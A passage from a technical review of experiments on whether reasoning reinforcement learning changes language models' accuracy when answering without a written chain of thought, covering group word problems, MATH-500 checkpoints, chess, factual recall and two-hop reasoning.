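| Group, four-layer networks, 128 moves | Ceiling for long inputs | Trained without a chain | Chain-trained, chain kept | Chain-trained, chain erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z60 | 1 | about 1 | 1 | about 1/60 |
| A4 × Z5 | 1 | about 1/4 | 1 | about 1/60 |
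| A5 | about 1/60 | about 1/60 | 1 | about 1/60 |

Networks trained without a chain of thought learned to solve Z60 problems in one pass. Networks trained with a chain of thought solved the same problems perfectly in writing, but did no better than chance when they had to answer without it. This suggests that learning to solve a problem in writing doesn't automatically teach a network to solve it in one pass, even when the task is simple.

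Both kinds of training on Z60 used the same intermediate results as targets, but the network had different information available at each step. To write the tenth result, a chain-trained network could take the ninth and add one more turn, while a network without a chain had to compute the result directly from all ten turns. The written results removed any need to learn the one-pass method, much as copying an answer from a chain removes the need to compute it.

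This is evidence that learning to reason in writing doesn't automatically produce amortization. It is weaker evidence against spillover, which would mainly improve direct answers to the small steps in a chain. The chain-trained networks had learned to combine two moves in a single pass, but He and colleagues didn't report testing direct answers on problems with only two moves.

The experiment also made it hard to detect any ability the networks had to answer directly. They had always read their final answer from a chain of genuine results and had never had to answer after filler. He et al. attribute the drop on tasks with a ceiling of 1 to how the network produces its answer, not to the task. Briefly retraining the networks on direct answers might have uncovered some of this ability, but they report no such test.

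Direct practice on Z60 worked only when the networks had a target at every position. Networks trained on the final answer alone stayed at chance, even with eight moves. An outcome reward provides no more detail than a final answer, so direct-answer RL from scratch might have failed too. That makes the lack of transfer less surprising by the standard set out for the five-arm experiment. The networks were also tiny, had no pretraining, and learned mostly from supervised training, with RL used only on A5. A large language model starts with many direct skills and could respond differently.

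Two further results suggest that what a network can learn often limits it more than its depth does. On A4 × Z5, the networks without a chain learned to narrow the answer to four candidates and then guessed, although a complete shallow solution exists. When He and colleagues trained four-layer networks to write only every second intermediate result, or fewer, accuracy stayed at chance, even though a network that can track 30 moves should easily combine two at a time. He and colleagues trained on the shortened chain from the start, whereas Tsilivis and colleagues removed steps gradually and often succeeded.

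### Qwen3 on the same problem

He and colleagues also gave the word problem to Qwen3 models in ordinary language. Each prompt described an object's starting orientation and a series of rotations, and included a table showing the result of each rotation from every orientation. The models could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. In a separate task, they had to count marked items in a text that grew longer with $n$.

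| Qwen3-32B | $n=4$, chain | $n=4$, filler | $n=8$, chain | $n=8$, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Z60 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Counting marked items | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.38 |

The researchers report that they were wrong to expect filler to do almost no harm on Z60 or the counting task. They had expected this because one pass can in principle solve both. With a chain, the models seem to have solved all the groups the same way, by following the table one rotation at a time.

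The Z60 result is weaker evidence here than in the small networks. The prompts used the same names of orientations for every group, so only the table showed that the rotations worked like turns of a dial. To use addition, the model would first have had to work out which name stood for which number. Its failure to do this in one pass doesn't show that it can't do ordinary addition directly. He and colleagues tested only the released Qwen3 models on this task, so the results can't show whether reasoning RL raised or lowered their direct accuracy.

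The counting scores show how far a real model can fall short of its theoretical limit. Counting is well within the power of a fixed-depth circuit, and Qwen3-32B did it almost perfectly without a chain when $n$ was 4. When $n$ was 16, its accuracy was 0.17 without a chain and 0.97 with one.

### Errors that depth doesn't explain

A written chain can help even when one pass has enough depth, because it divides a choice among many answers into several smaller choices. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, argue that the error in choosing among $m$ possible answers grows in proportion to

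$$m^{2/d}\,D^{-1/d},$$

where $D$ is the number of training examples and $d$ measures how many independent ways the inputs can vary. (This $d$ has nothing to do with circuit depth.) The reasoning is that more possible answers leave fewer examples of each and less room between them, so the model has to separate them more sharply.

Suppose $d$ is 4, which makes the error of a choice among $m$ options proportional to $\sqrt m$ for a given amount of data. Choosing directly among 10,000 answers gives an error of 100 in arbitrary units. Four successive choices among ten options also lead to 10,000 answers, but their errors add up to only $4\sqrt{10}$, or about 12.6. With just four possible answers, choosing directly gives an error of 2, while the errors of two successive choices between two options add up to about 2.8, so writing out the steps increases the error.

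On this theory, practice can improve direct answers, but slowly. With $d = 4$, halving the error takes 16 times as many examples. The formulas give upper bounds on error and assume, among other simplifications, that similar inputs tend to have the same answer. In an image-classification experiment, Nadgir and colleagues found the predicted pattern when they grouped images by meaning but not when they grouped them at random. Arithmetic may be closer to the random case, since changing one digit of a problem changes its answer.

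### What the theorems leave open

The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow indefinitely, and the length at which a limit takes effect depends on the size of the network. Parity (whether a list contains an odd number of ones) shows how much this can matter. Li and colleagues prove a tighter limit than TC⁰ for networks that store numbers with a fixed number of bits, as real ones do. Under that limit, such networks can't solve parity in one pass when inputs are long enough, and the proof relies on no unproven conjecture. Yet the small networks that He and colleagues trained without a chain were at least 99.7% accurate in 15 of 18 runs on lists of 8 to 256 bits.

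Most questions people ask a language model have a bounded length, and many need only a few dependent steps. The theorems put no useful limit on how many of these questions a model with dozens of layers could learn to answer directly. They don't guarantee any particular accuracy either, so they are compatible with both atrophy and large gains.

If single-pass accuracy doesn't improve after reasoning RL, that result is informative only for problems that one pass can solve. Those problems are hard to identify in ordinary mathematics, because the highest score a model could reach in a single pass on a benchmark such as MATH-500 is unknown. If a model gets 30% of the problems right without written reasoning, the theorems don't establish whether the other 70% are beyond a single pass or whether the model hasn't learned to answer them that way.

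## Direct-answer accuracy during reasoning training

Several experiments nearly match a design that forces one base model to answer directly before, during and after reasoning RL, but each lacks a different part of it.

### Forced answers on MATH-500

He and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on mathematics problems and forced direct answers from 22 checkpoints. Some runs rewarded correct final answers, and others used the random reward described earlier. These are the main results, including every usable checkpoint from the runs with correct rewards:

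| Starting model | Reward | Step | Problems | Full chain | Empty block | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | correct | 25 | 64 | 0.891 | 0.297 | 0.258 |
| Qwen3-4B | correct | 50 | 64 | 0.953 | 0.312 | 0.297 |
| Qwen3-4B | correct | 425 | 500 | 0.573 | 0.218 | 0.205 |
| Qwen3-8B | correct | 45 | 500 | 0.853 | 0.304 | 0.266 |
| Qwen3-8B | correct | 255 | 500 | 0.782 | 0.274 | 0.188 |
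| Qwen3-14B | correct | 110 | 500 | 0.874 | 0.340 | 0.316 |
| Qwen3-4B | random | 25 | 200 | 0.870 | 0.280 | 0.226 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | random | 25 | 500 | 0.573 | 0.274 | 0.258 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | random | 300 | 500 | 0.594 | 0.274 | 0.222 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | random | 30 | 500 | 0.615 | 0.320 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | random | 150 | 500 | 0.695 | 0.304 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | random | 300 | 500 | 0.644 | 0.310 | 0.286 |

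The Qwen3-8B run with correct rewards offers the best comparison over time, because both of its checkpoints answered all 500 problems. Between steps 45 and 255, its empty-chain accuracy fell from 0.304 to 0.274, or by 15 problems, and its full-chain accuracy fell from 0.853 to 0.782. A decline in both doesn't match the atrophy account. Part of the full-chain decline may come from the test itself, because He and colleagues limited chains to 8,192 tokens for models of this size, and a model that had learned to write more would reach that limit more often.

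The fall in direct accuracy could also be chance. He and colleagues recorded four answers to each of 500 problems, but the four should be identical, because with an empty reasoning block they all start from the same text and the model always picks its most likely next token. That leaves 500 independent results rather than 2,000. A net loss of 15 problems exceeds two standard errors only if at most 56 problems changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. He and colleagues kept only the totals, so the number of changes is unknown.

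The random-reward runs show roughly how much direct accuracy moves without a useful training signal. Over steps 30 to 300, the direct accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base stayed between 0.300 and 0.336. Its largest fall, from step 105 to step 195, was 3.6 points, slightly more than the three-point fall under correct rewards. In the same run, accuracy with the chain rose by eight points between steps 30 and 150, while direct accuracy fell by 1.6. That rise probably came from a change in how the model wrote, as mode control predicts.

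Under correct rewards, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell more when its thinking block contained filler (7.8 points) or random tokens (8.7 points) than when the block was empty. This could be atrophy, but another result suggests that the model had become worse at handling strange text in the block. When He and colleagues filled the block with the model's own chain of thought in random token order, accuracy was 0.271 at step 45 and 0.079 at step 255. The step-255 checkpoint scored 0.274 with an empty block, so the scrambled text must have interfered with answers the model could otherwise give.

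Qwen3-4B's direct accuracy was eight or nine points lower at step 425 than at steps 25 and 50. However, each early score comes from only 64 problems and has a standard error of almost six points. The model's accuracy with written reasoning had also dropped to 0.573 by step 425, so something had gone wrong with the whole run.

Two of the checkpoints that He and colleagues excluded may still be informative. After 285 steps of random rewards, Qwen3-8B scored exactly 0.325 on 200 problems in every condition. This would happen if the model had stopped writing anything in its thinking block, because there would be nothing to replace or shuffle. The 0.325 would then be a direct-answer score, as good as those of the other 8B checkpoints. Qwen3-4B scored 0.020 in every condition after 475 steps of random rewards, compared with 0.280 for its direct answers at step 25. If its thinking block was also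 empty, its direct-answer accuracy had collapsed, although a score that low probably means it could no longer complete the answer line properly.

### Base models and released models

All the runs with correct rewards started from released Qwen3 models, which Alibaba had already trained to reason. The base models, which had not had that training, received only random rewards. He and colleagues also report no scores from before the first step, so their results can't show any early change in direct answers.

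The checkpoints allow a rough comparison of models before and after all of Alibaba's reasoning training, because some of them had little further training. These are Qwen3-8B-Base after 30 steps, the released Qwen3-8B after 45 steps, and the two 4B models after 25 steps with random rewards. With a chain, the released 8B model scored 24 points higher than its base model, and the released 4B model scored 30 points higher. With an empty block, the released 8B model scored 1.6 points lower and the released 4B model 0.6 points higher, both well within the sampling error of about three or four points.

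This comparison supports mode control better than any other on MATH-500, because written accuracy rose so much while direct accuracy hardly changed. It is also evidence against large amortization and severe atrophy. But it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. As Tang and colleagues note, Qwen3's developers followed reasoning RL with a supervised stage called Thinking Mode Fusion, which trains the model on long chains and short responses together. If RL had reduced direct accuracy, the training on short responses could have restored it.

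For the same reason, Qwen3's published scores in non-thinking mode don't isolate the effect of RL, because any score measured after the fusion stage also reflects this practice. Non-thinking replies are not direct answers either. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B got 93.2% of MATH-500 right in no-think mode, compared with 30.4% for the checkpoint that He and colleagues forced to answer at step 45.

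He and colleagues also tested four models without training them further: Qwen3-32B and three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights. Without the content of a reasoning chain, they scored between 0.13 and 0.33 on MATH-500, and the largest model scored highest. Including the chain raised accuracy by 0.52 to 0.60 at every size. Larger models can evidently answer more of these problems in a single pass, but the comparison doesn't show what reasoning training contributed, because the models differ in both size and training history. On AIME, Qwen3-32B got nothing right with an empty reasoning block. Problems this hard can't reveal atrophy, because the model's direct accuracy is already zero and can't fall.

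### Next-token prediction with and without reasoning

The next-token experiment by Tang and colleagues avoids two of these problems because it rewarded correct predictions and measured accuracy with and without reasoning at several checkpoints of the same run. Accuracy with reasoning rose from 0.29 to 0.55, while accuracy without it stayed at about 0.48.

At the start, reasoning made the predictions much worse. The first 19 points of improvement only brought the reasoned predictions up to the accuracy the model already had in a single pass. The model may have gained these points by learning to write down its immediate guess. In one published example that fits this explanation, the text is a numbered solution that breaks off after "4.", and the model writes a few lines guessing how the next step might begin before it predicts the word "Compute". Predicting that word hardly requires written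 reasoning, and Tang and colleagues conclude that much of the reasoning in this run amounted to completing the local pattern.

By the end of training, reasoning was seven percentage points more accurate than immediate prediction. If the model had learned to get a quarter of that advantage in a single pass, immediate accuracy would have risen by less than two points, which the experiment could easily have missed. There may have been more than seven points to learn, because the two methods could be right about different tokens. For example, reasoning might correct 15% of the immediate predictions and make another 8% wrong. The net gain would be seven points, but a model that learned only the corrections could gain 15.

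Tang and colleagues also recorded entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. They had chosen the test tokens from the 20% with the highest entropy, and entropy at those positions barely changed during training. Entropy can change before any prediction switches from wrong to right, so this is further evidence that the run left immediate predictions about as they were.

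The result favours mode control, but the model had been fine-tuned on 152,000 long chains before this run began, so any effect those chains had on its direct predictions came before the first measurement.

### Chess moves chosen after a written trace

Chess is a convenient test of immediate answers because a model can give a move in a few tokens and a chess program can evaluate it. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on records of human games. They then fine-tuned the models on written traces and used GRPO to train them on chess puzzles. Each trace is a list of possible continuations, written as moves without ordinary language, from which the model picks its answer. The reward is 1 if every move in the solution is right and 0 otherwise.

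Shen and colleagues compared the probability of each legal move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On harder ones, it raised some correct moves from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves. These changes could pass for changes in the model's intuition about a position. After fine-tuning and RL, however, the probabilities come from moves chosen *after* a trace. For a move $a$ in position $s$, Shen and colleagues sampled 128 traces $r_1, \dots, r_{128}$ and calculated

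$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{k=1}^{128} \pi(a \mid s, r_k).$$

Suppose the model gives the winning move a probability of 0.9 when the trace mentions it and 0.1 when it doesn't. If half the traces mention the move, its average probability across traces is 0.5. If RL teaches the model to mention it in three-quarters of the traces, the average rises to 0.7. This calculation doesn't include the probability of choosing the move with no trace, which could have risen or fallen.

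In this study, only the pretrained models and one version fine-tuned on answers alone chose their moves without a trace, and neither then went through RL. Testing direct answers after RL would be easy. A special marker at the end of the prompt triggers the trace, so an experimenter could omit the marker and score the legal moves directly, as Shen and colleagues did for the pretrained models.

The traces contain some evidence for spillover. In two runs, with models of 20 and 50 million weights, the moves proposed in the traces improved during RL, as judged by Stockfish, a very strong chess program. The model's own moves improved more than the replies it predicted from its opponent. Each move is only four tokens long, so proposing one is the kind of small step that, on the spillover account, RL should improve. The first move in a trace is almost a direct answer, because the model has written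 nothing before it. But Shen and colleagues averaged over all the candidate first moves in a trace, including later ones that the model could choose after seeing the earlier ones. They could test for spillover by scoring the first proposal separately at each checkpoint.

Shen and colleagues also compared models fine-tuned on the same number of puzzles. Models trained on traces followed by answers solved fewer puzzles at the first attempt than models trained on answers alone. They suggest two reasons. First, the traces require the model to predict the opponent's moves, which may differ from the moves in the puzzle. Second, the answer's tokens are a much smaller share of the training text when a trace comes first, so they influence the weights less. The second reason resembles the weak learning signal in the atrophy account. However, the trace-trained models wrote traces during the test, so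 their lower scores don't show how well they could answer without one.

### Where the answer appears in the chain

If reasoning RL amortized whole chains, correct answers should appear earlier in the chain as training went on. In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find where an answer first appears. They split a chain into sentences, and after each sentence a program extracts a candidate answer from the text so far and checks it. They count the answer as appearing at the first sentence where this succeeds.

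They applied this to a GRPO run that started from Qwen3-4B-Base and, like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, rewarded only correct answers and the right format. As the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 improved, it used more words associated with checking, both before and after the answer emerged. The increase before the answer is hard to reconcile with strong amortization, since a model that could produce answers in a single pass would have less to check before giving them. The increase doesn't prove that answers came later, because the model could have written more checks and less of everything else.

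One example in the paper fits amortization a little better. At an early training step, the model needs additional reasoning to reach the correct answer. At a later step, it reaches the answer and then does another check. But a single example can't establish a trend, and the model could also reach the answer sooner by making fewer false starts.

A proper test would count the sentences or tokens before the answer, because the answer's relative position can be misleading. Suppose the answer first appears in sentence 20 of a 40-sentence chain, and after more training it first appears in sentence 30 of a 100-sentence chain. Its relative position has moved from 50% to 30% of the way through the chain, but the model now writes ten more sentences before reaching it.

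A model that has finished its reasoning training still reaches its answers gradually. When He and colleagues kept only the first quarter of Qwen3-32B's reasoning chains on AIME 2024, the text contained the correct answer for 15.8% of the problems. When they kept three-quarters, it contained the correct answer for 68.3%. If training had taught the model to do most of this reasoning without writing it out, far more of the answers should have appeared near the start.

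Wei and colleagues' training method shows that a chain can shrink without amortization. When a successful chain continues after the answer has emerged, they cut it at a point where the answer is secure and have the model write its final reply from there. They then add the shortened version to the same GRPO group and score it higher than the original. This shortened the chains while preserving accuracy, but most of the reduction came from text after the answer, and the model still wrote out the reasoning that led to it.

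### What direct practice can achieve

A flat result is easier to interpret if we know roughly how much direct accuracy could have risen. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes an RL run that trained Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, on four-digit multiplication. The model could write filler tokens, such as a count or a row of dots, before its answer. Filler contains no partial products, so this training is more like practice at direct answers than ordinary reasoning RL.

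After 114 steps, the model's baseline accuracy, measured without filler, had risen from 42.0% to 66.5%. By then, filler did not help. In a larger test of 10,000 problems, the trained model got 73.19% right without filler and 73.62% with random numbers inserted as filler, a difference smaller than the sampling error. The training had therefore improved the answers themselves and had not taught the model to use filler for computation. These scores measure direct answers only if the model wrote no working, and even then it needs more than one pass to write a seven- or eight-digit product.

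If these are direct scores, the gain of 24.5 points is many times larger than any rise in direct accuracy during He and colleagues' runs. This contrast would be expected if a reward improves direct answers mainly when the model gives them during training, though multiplication may also be easier to improve than competition mathematics. Yu and colleagues' results on 40 puzzle tasks give some support to the first explanation. A model that relies little on its chain is in effect practicing direct answers, and across those tasks the gain in accuracy had no clear relation to whether the answers came to depend more on the chain (the rank correlation was 0.17).

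### How large an effect the tests could have missed

Together, the measurements fit mode control best. Direct accuracy on MATH-500 was much the same before and after Alibaba's reasoning training, and it changed little in the runs that stayed healthy. The accuracy of immediate predictions also stayed level in the next-token run. Where direct accuracy fell, written accuracy fell too, so those declines are poor evidence for atrophy in particular. But tests of this size can detect only fairly large effects.

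If two checkpoints answer the same $N$ problems and a share $q$ of the answers changes between right and wrong, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about

$$\sqrt{q/N},$$

provided the net change is small. Suppose 15% of the answers change. With the 500 problems of MATH-500, the standard error is then 1.7 percentage points. A real effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or nearly five points, for the test to have an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level. With the 2,048 tokens in Tang and colleagues' experiment, the same calculation gives about 2.4 points.

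The spillover account is also consistent with smaller effects than that. In the three-parameter toy model, a ten-point gain in written accuracy came with a four-point gain in direct accuracy. A test on MATH-500 would detect a four-point gain about two times in three, but a two-point gain only about one time in five. The flat results are therefore compatible with either modest spillover or modest atrophy.

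These results are hard to reconcile with large amortization, in which training moves much of the benefit of written reasoning into the immediate answer. At step 45, reasoning in writing before answering raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 55 points. If the next 210 steps had moved a fifth of that gain into the immediate answer, direct accuracy would have risen by 11 points, but it fell by three. The comparison between base and released models covers a longer stretch of training and supports the same conclusion, since a transfer of that size would be visible there too.

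Training could still have a large effect on certain problems. Spillover and amortization both predict the biggest gains on problems that need few steps, but neither He and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues grouped their results by number of steps. A ten-point gain on the simplest fifth of MATH-500 would raise the overall score by two points, and a test of 500 problems would fail to detect a rise that small about four times out of five.

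## Recalling and combining facts without written steps

Nobody knows how many MATH-500 problems a model could solve in a single pass, so a flat score is hard to interpret. Questions about single facts reduce this problem. To name Canberra as the capital of Australia, a model has to retrieve one association from its weights, without a long series of dependent steps. If the weights contain the fact and the model still answers incorrectly, the fixed number of layers is probably not the cause, and training could improve the answer.

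An evaluator first needs evidence that the weights contain the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a test from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia. They showed a model the passage leading up to a fact and counted the fact as stored if the model could usually complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They counted a fact as known only if the model passed a harder test, which required it to usually answer each of four questions correctly. Two questions asked for one of the two things the fact connects, and two asked for the other. For instance, a model may be able to name the place where Oasis played its first gig, but not the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

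Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% without thinking. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but did not know directly. The test for direct recall is strict, since a model with an independent 0.93 probability of passing each of the four questions would still fail on a quarter of the facts. Even so, direct recall has room to improve in models that have already had reasoning training. Calderon and colleagues did not test the same models before that training, so the training could have widened or narrowed the gap between storage and direct recall.

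A model may need more computation to recall even a single fact than it gets from processing the question alone. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 mostly one-step questions, accuracy was 20.6% with thinking off and 26.2% with this filler. On EntityQuestions, which uses simple question templates, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. To test whether the model just does better in thinking mode because it has had more practice there, Gekhman and colleagues also tried the sentence only once. Accuracy was consistently higher with the long filler than with the single sentence, which suggests that the extra computation helps.

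Filler adds positions but no layers, so its benefit doesn't imply that recall needs more depth. Facts that are hard to recall may need more parallel computation than a short question allows. Making the model answer immediately after the question can therefore understate what it has stored, even when the fact is simple.

### Reinforcement learning on direct recall

Yang and colleagues tested whether practice helps models recall facts they already store. They used GRPO to train three models on four sets of factual questions, allowing no written reasoning. The sets included trivia questions from TriviaQA and questions from PopQA about people, places and works, many of them obscure.

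| Direct accuracy before → after RL | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| Natural Questions | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| PopQA | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

Across the twelve combinations, accuracy rose by an average of 27% relative to its starting value. Yang and colleagues had removed test questions that asked for the same facts as the training questions, so the models could not have learned the answers during RL. They conclude that the correct answers already had some probability before training, and that training made them the most likely.

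To check this, they sampled 128 answers to each question from the original model, then looked at the Natural Questions items where its most likely answer was wrong. The trained model got about 52% of these right when the correct answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the samples, but only 6–13% when it had never appeared. The trained model also did about as well with one or two attempts as the original model did with 16 or 32, though the gap mostly closed when each had 256 attempts.

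The most useful training questions were those whose right answer never appeared in the 128 samples. Training on a set of these alone produced 83% of the full gain, while training on the same number of questions that the model already got right more than half the time produced 31%.

GRPO's arithmetic makes this less surprising. A right answer with a probability of 1 in 200 will be missing from 128 samples about 53% of the time. Training draws five answers per question in each of eight passes through the data, or 40 in all. Even if the probability never rises, there is an 18% chance that at least one of those 40 is right. When one answer in five is right, its advantage is +2, so the update pushes the model strongly toward an answer it almost never gave.

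Some of the measured gain may come from clearer answers. Another language model judged correctness for both the reward and the test, and Yang and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human annotators. Of 100 answers sampled before RL, the annotators accepted 56 and the judge accepted 45. Of 100 sampled after RL, the annotators accepted 64 and the judge accepted 59. The gain was therefore eight points by the annotators' count and 14 by the judge's, although samples this small leave the true difference uncertain.

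The gains also depended on the reward. When Yang and colleagues rewarded only exact matches with the reference answer, as many reasoning-RL setups do, correct answers that were worded differently received no reward, and the gains on Natural Questions shrank to between one and four points.

This experiment is the direct-practice arm of the five-arm design. It shows that reinforcement learning that rewards direct recall can improve it. The result doesn't help choose between the four accounts, because they differ on the effects of training on chains and these models wrote no chains. But if chain RL left direct accuracy on Natural Questions unchanged, a lack of room for improvement would be a poor explanation.

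### Reaching facts by writing

Reasoning models often recall facts better than ordinary ones, but much of the advantage comes from the reasoning they write out. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) asked models what medical codes mean, among other facts. Code 57.95, for example, stands for replacing a urinary catheter. A reasoning model may first recall the chapter of the code book, then the range from 57.0 to 57.99, and then the procedure.

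On these medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.8% and DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary counterpart, scored 54.1%. The prompt asked for only the final answer, but R1 still reasoned before giving it, so the 24-point gap doesn't measure a difference in direct answers. When Zhang and colleagues told both models to work through the code hierarchy in writing, V3 rose to 71.7% and R1 to 79.2%. V3 evidently had many of the facts but needed a better way to search for them. This fits mode control, though Zhang and colleagues also caution that the released models may differ in other ways.

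They also ran a controlled experiment, in which they used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B-Instruct on 731 obscure facts that it couldn't recall. They then tested it on 208 facts that were common in pretraining text but that it had also failed to recall. Accuracy rose from 0% to 10.1%, while supervised training on the same 731 facts raised it to only 1%. The starting score was zero because they had kept only questions the model got wrong, so some of the rise could come from retesting alone, but the supervised result suggests that this effect is small.

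The experiment still doesn't isolate direct recall. Any response that contained an accepted answer earned the reward, and responses could run to 10,000 tokens. The model could therefore have improved by writing more related facts or guesses before or alongside its answer.

Gekhman and colleagues show that stating related facts can help a model recall an answer. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered incorrectly with thinking off. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. The researchers took the facts from its reasoning, removed any statement that gave the answer away, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking off. The model then answered correctly. On both of their question sets, such lists of facts helped considerably more than meaningless text of similar length. A model that learned to write better reminders would recall more facts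 only when it reasoned in writing, as mode control predicts.

The cost of losing the chain varies a great deal between models. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, forced three reasoning models to leave their thinking blocks empty:

| | TriviaQA, with reasoning | TriviaQA, empty block | Natural Questions, with reasoning | Natural Questions, empty block |
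|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 60.1% | 45.2% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 55.1% | 41.4% | 28.0% | 23.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.7% | 11.8% | 7.4% | 6.8% |

The average loss was 6.9 percentage points, which is consistent with all four accounts. The true loss may be larger, because a model given an empty block can still reason in its reply. Olmo-3-7B-Think scored 71.6% on competition mathematics with an empty block, which would be remarkable if it had answered immediately. If it also wrote out related facts before answering trivia questions, answering directly would have lowered its score further.

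Ma and Hewitt also came close to testing whether RL on written reasoning changes a model's single-pass answers. They trained gpt-oss-20b with RL on TriviaQA, letting it reason in writing before each answer. Accuracy with reasoning rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions. The reasoning remained short, averaging 94 tokens before training and 107 after. In many cases where only the trained model was right, it stated the answer earlier in its reasoning than the original model did. Ma and Hewitt suggest that the trained model sometimes just guesses better.

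Better early guesses would fit either spillover or amortization, because a guess made after a few words is nearly a direct answer. But the examples come from questions that the original model got wrong, where its reasoning was unlikely to contain the right answer early. A fairer comparison would use all the questions. A simpler test would give the trained model an empty reasoning block and compare its TriviaQA score with the original 45.2%. Ma and Hewitt report the trained model's scores only with reasoning allowed.

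### Combining facts in one pass

A question that depends on two facts is harder to answer without written steps than a separate question about each fact. To name the element whose atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death, a model has to recall that he died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. In a single pass, it has to retrieve the age in an earlier layer than the element. If it can look up elements only in its lower layers, it may retrieve the age too late to use it.

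Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether models can combine two facts without written steps. They used invented facts, so the models couldn't have already memorized the combinations. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 such pairs. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the combined question (where was Russ's spouse born?), answered both directly and with written steps. They tested the combined question on the other 243 pairs.

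The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly and usually combined them correctly in writing, but their direct answers were no better than chance, even with hundreds of examples of other pairs being combined both in writing and directly. Balesni and colleagues then trained the first fact of each pair into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second into higher ones, so that the model would reach them in the right order. That failed too, so the order in which the layers store the facts can't be the whole explanation.

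This result is evidence against the idea that practice with written steps automatically produces a general ability to combine facts in a single pass. However, it applies only to supervised training on newly learned facts, and the same models did better under other conditions. They could combine two invented facts if both had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with one from pretraining. For example, a model that had learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often say who created Kevin's favourite language.

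The result for shared documents suggests that RL could produce a limited form of amortization. In a successful chain, the model writes the two facts next to each other, and RL then trains it on that chain. This might help the model later combine the same two facts directly, but not pairs that never appeared together in its chains. Balesni and colleagues did not use RL, so this is a conjecture.

With facts from pretraining, newer models have become much better at answering such questions at once. One test used chains of facts such as atomic numbers, ages at death and prize winners:

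| Answered at once | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

The filler was a count from 1 to 300, placed after the question. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse on this test than the older Opus 4, and no model did much better than chance on questions that took four steps. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

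Looking up facts in sequence is much harder for a language model than recalling the same number of facts in parallel. Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right when it had to add two recalled numbers, which the network can retrieve in parallel, but only 7.3% when it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum. Yet it answered two- and three-step questions perfectly when the prompt repeated the question and included tables of all the facts it needed. The network therefore has enough layers for three lookups in a row. It has difficulty retrieving facts from its weights in the middle of a sequence, which training could conceivably improve.

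We can't tell from these scores whether reasoning RL has improved this ability. The models differ in size and pretraining as well as in RL, so neither the rise from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro nor the drop from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 has a single likely cause. The gap between two models also depends on which facts are tested. Gemini 3 Pro's large lead over Opus 4 almost disappeared on two-step questions about a subset of better-known facts, where Gemini scored 53% and Opus 4 scored 52%. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning also can't be turned off. The test counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, but it may have missed some hidden reasoning.

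Even a clean comparison of one model before and after RL would need to test the model on each fact separately. As with two-step calculations, better recall of each fact would by itself raise accuracy on questions that combine them. That gain would be spillover, and only a gain larger than better recall could explain would point to amortization.
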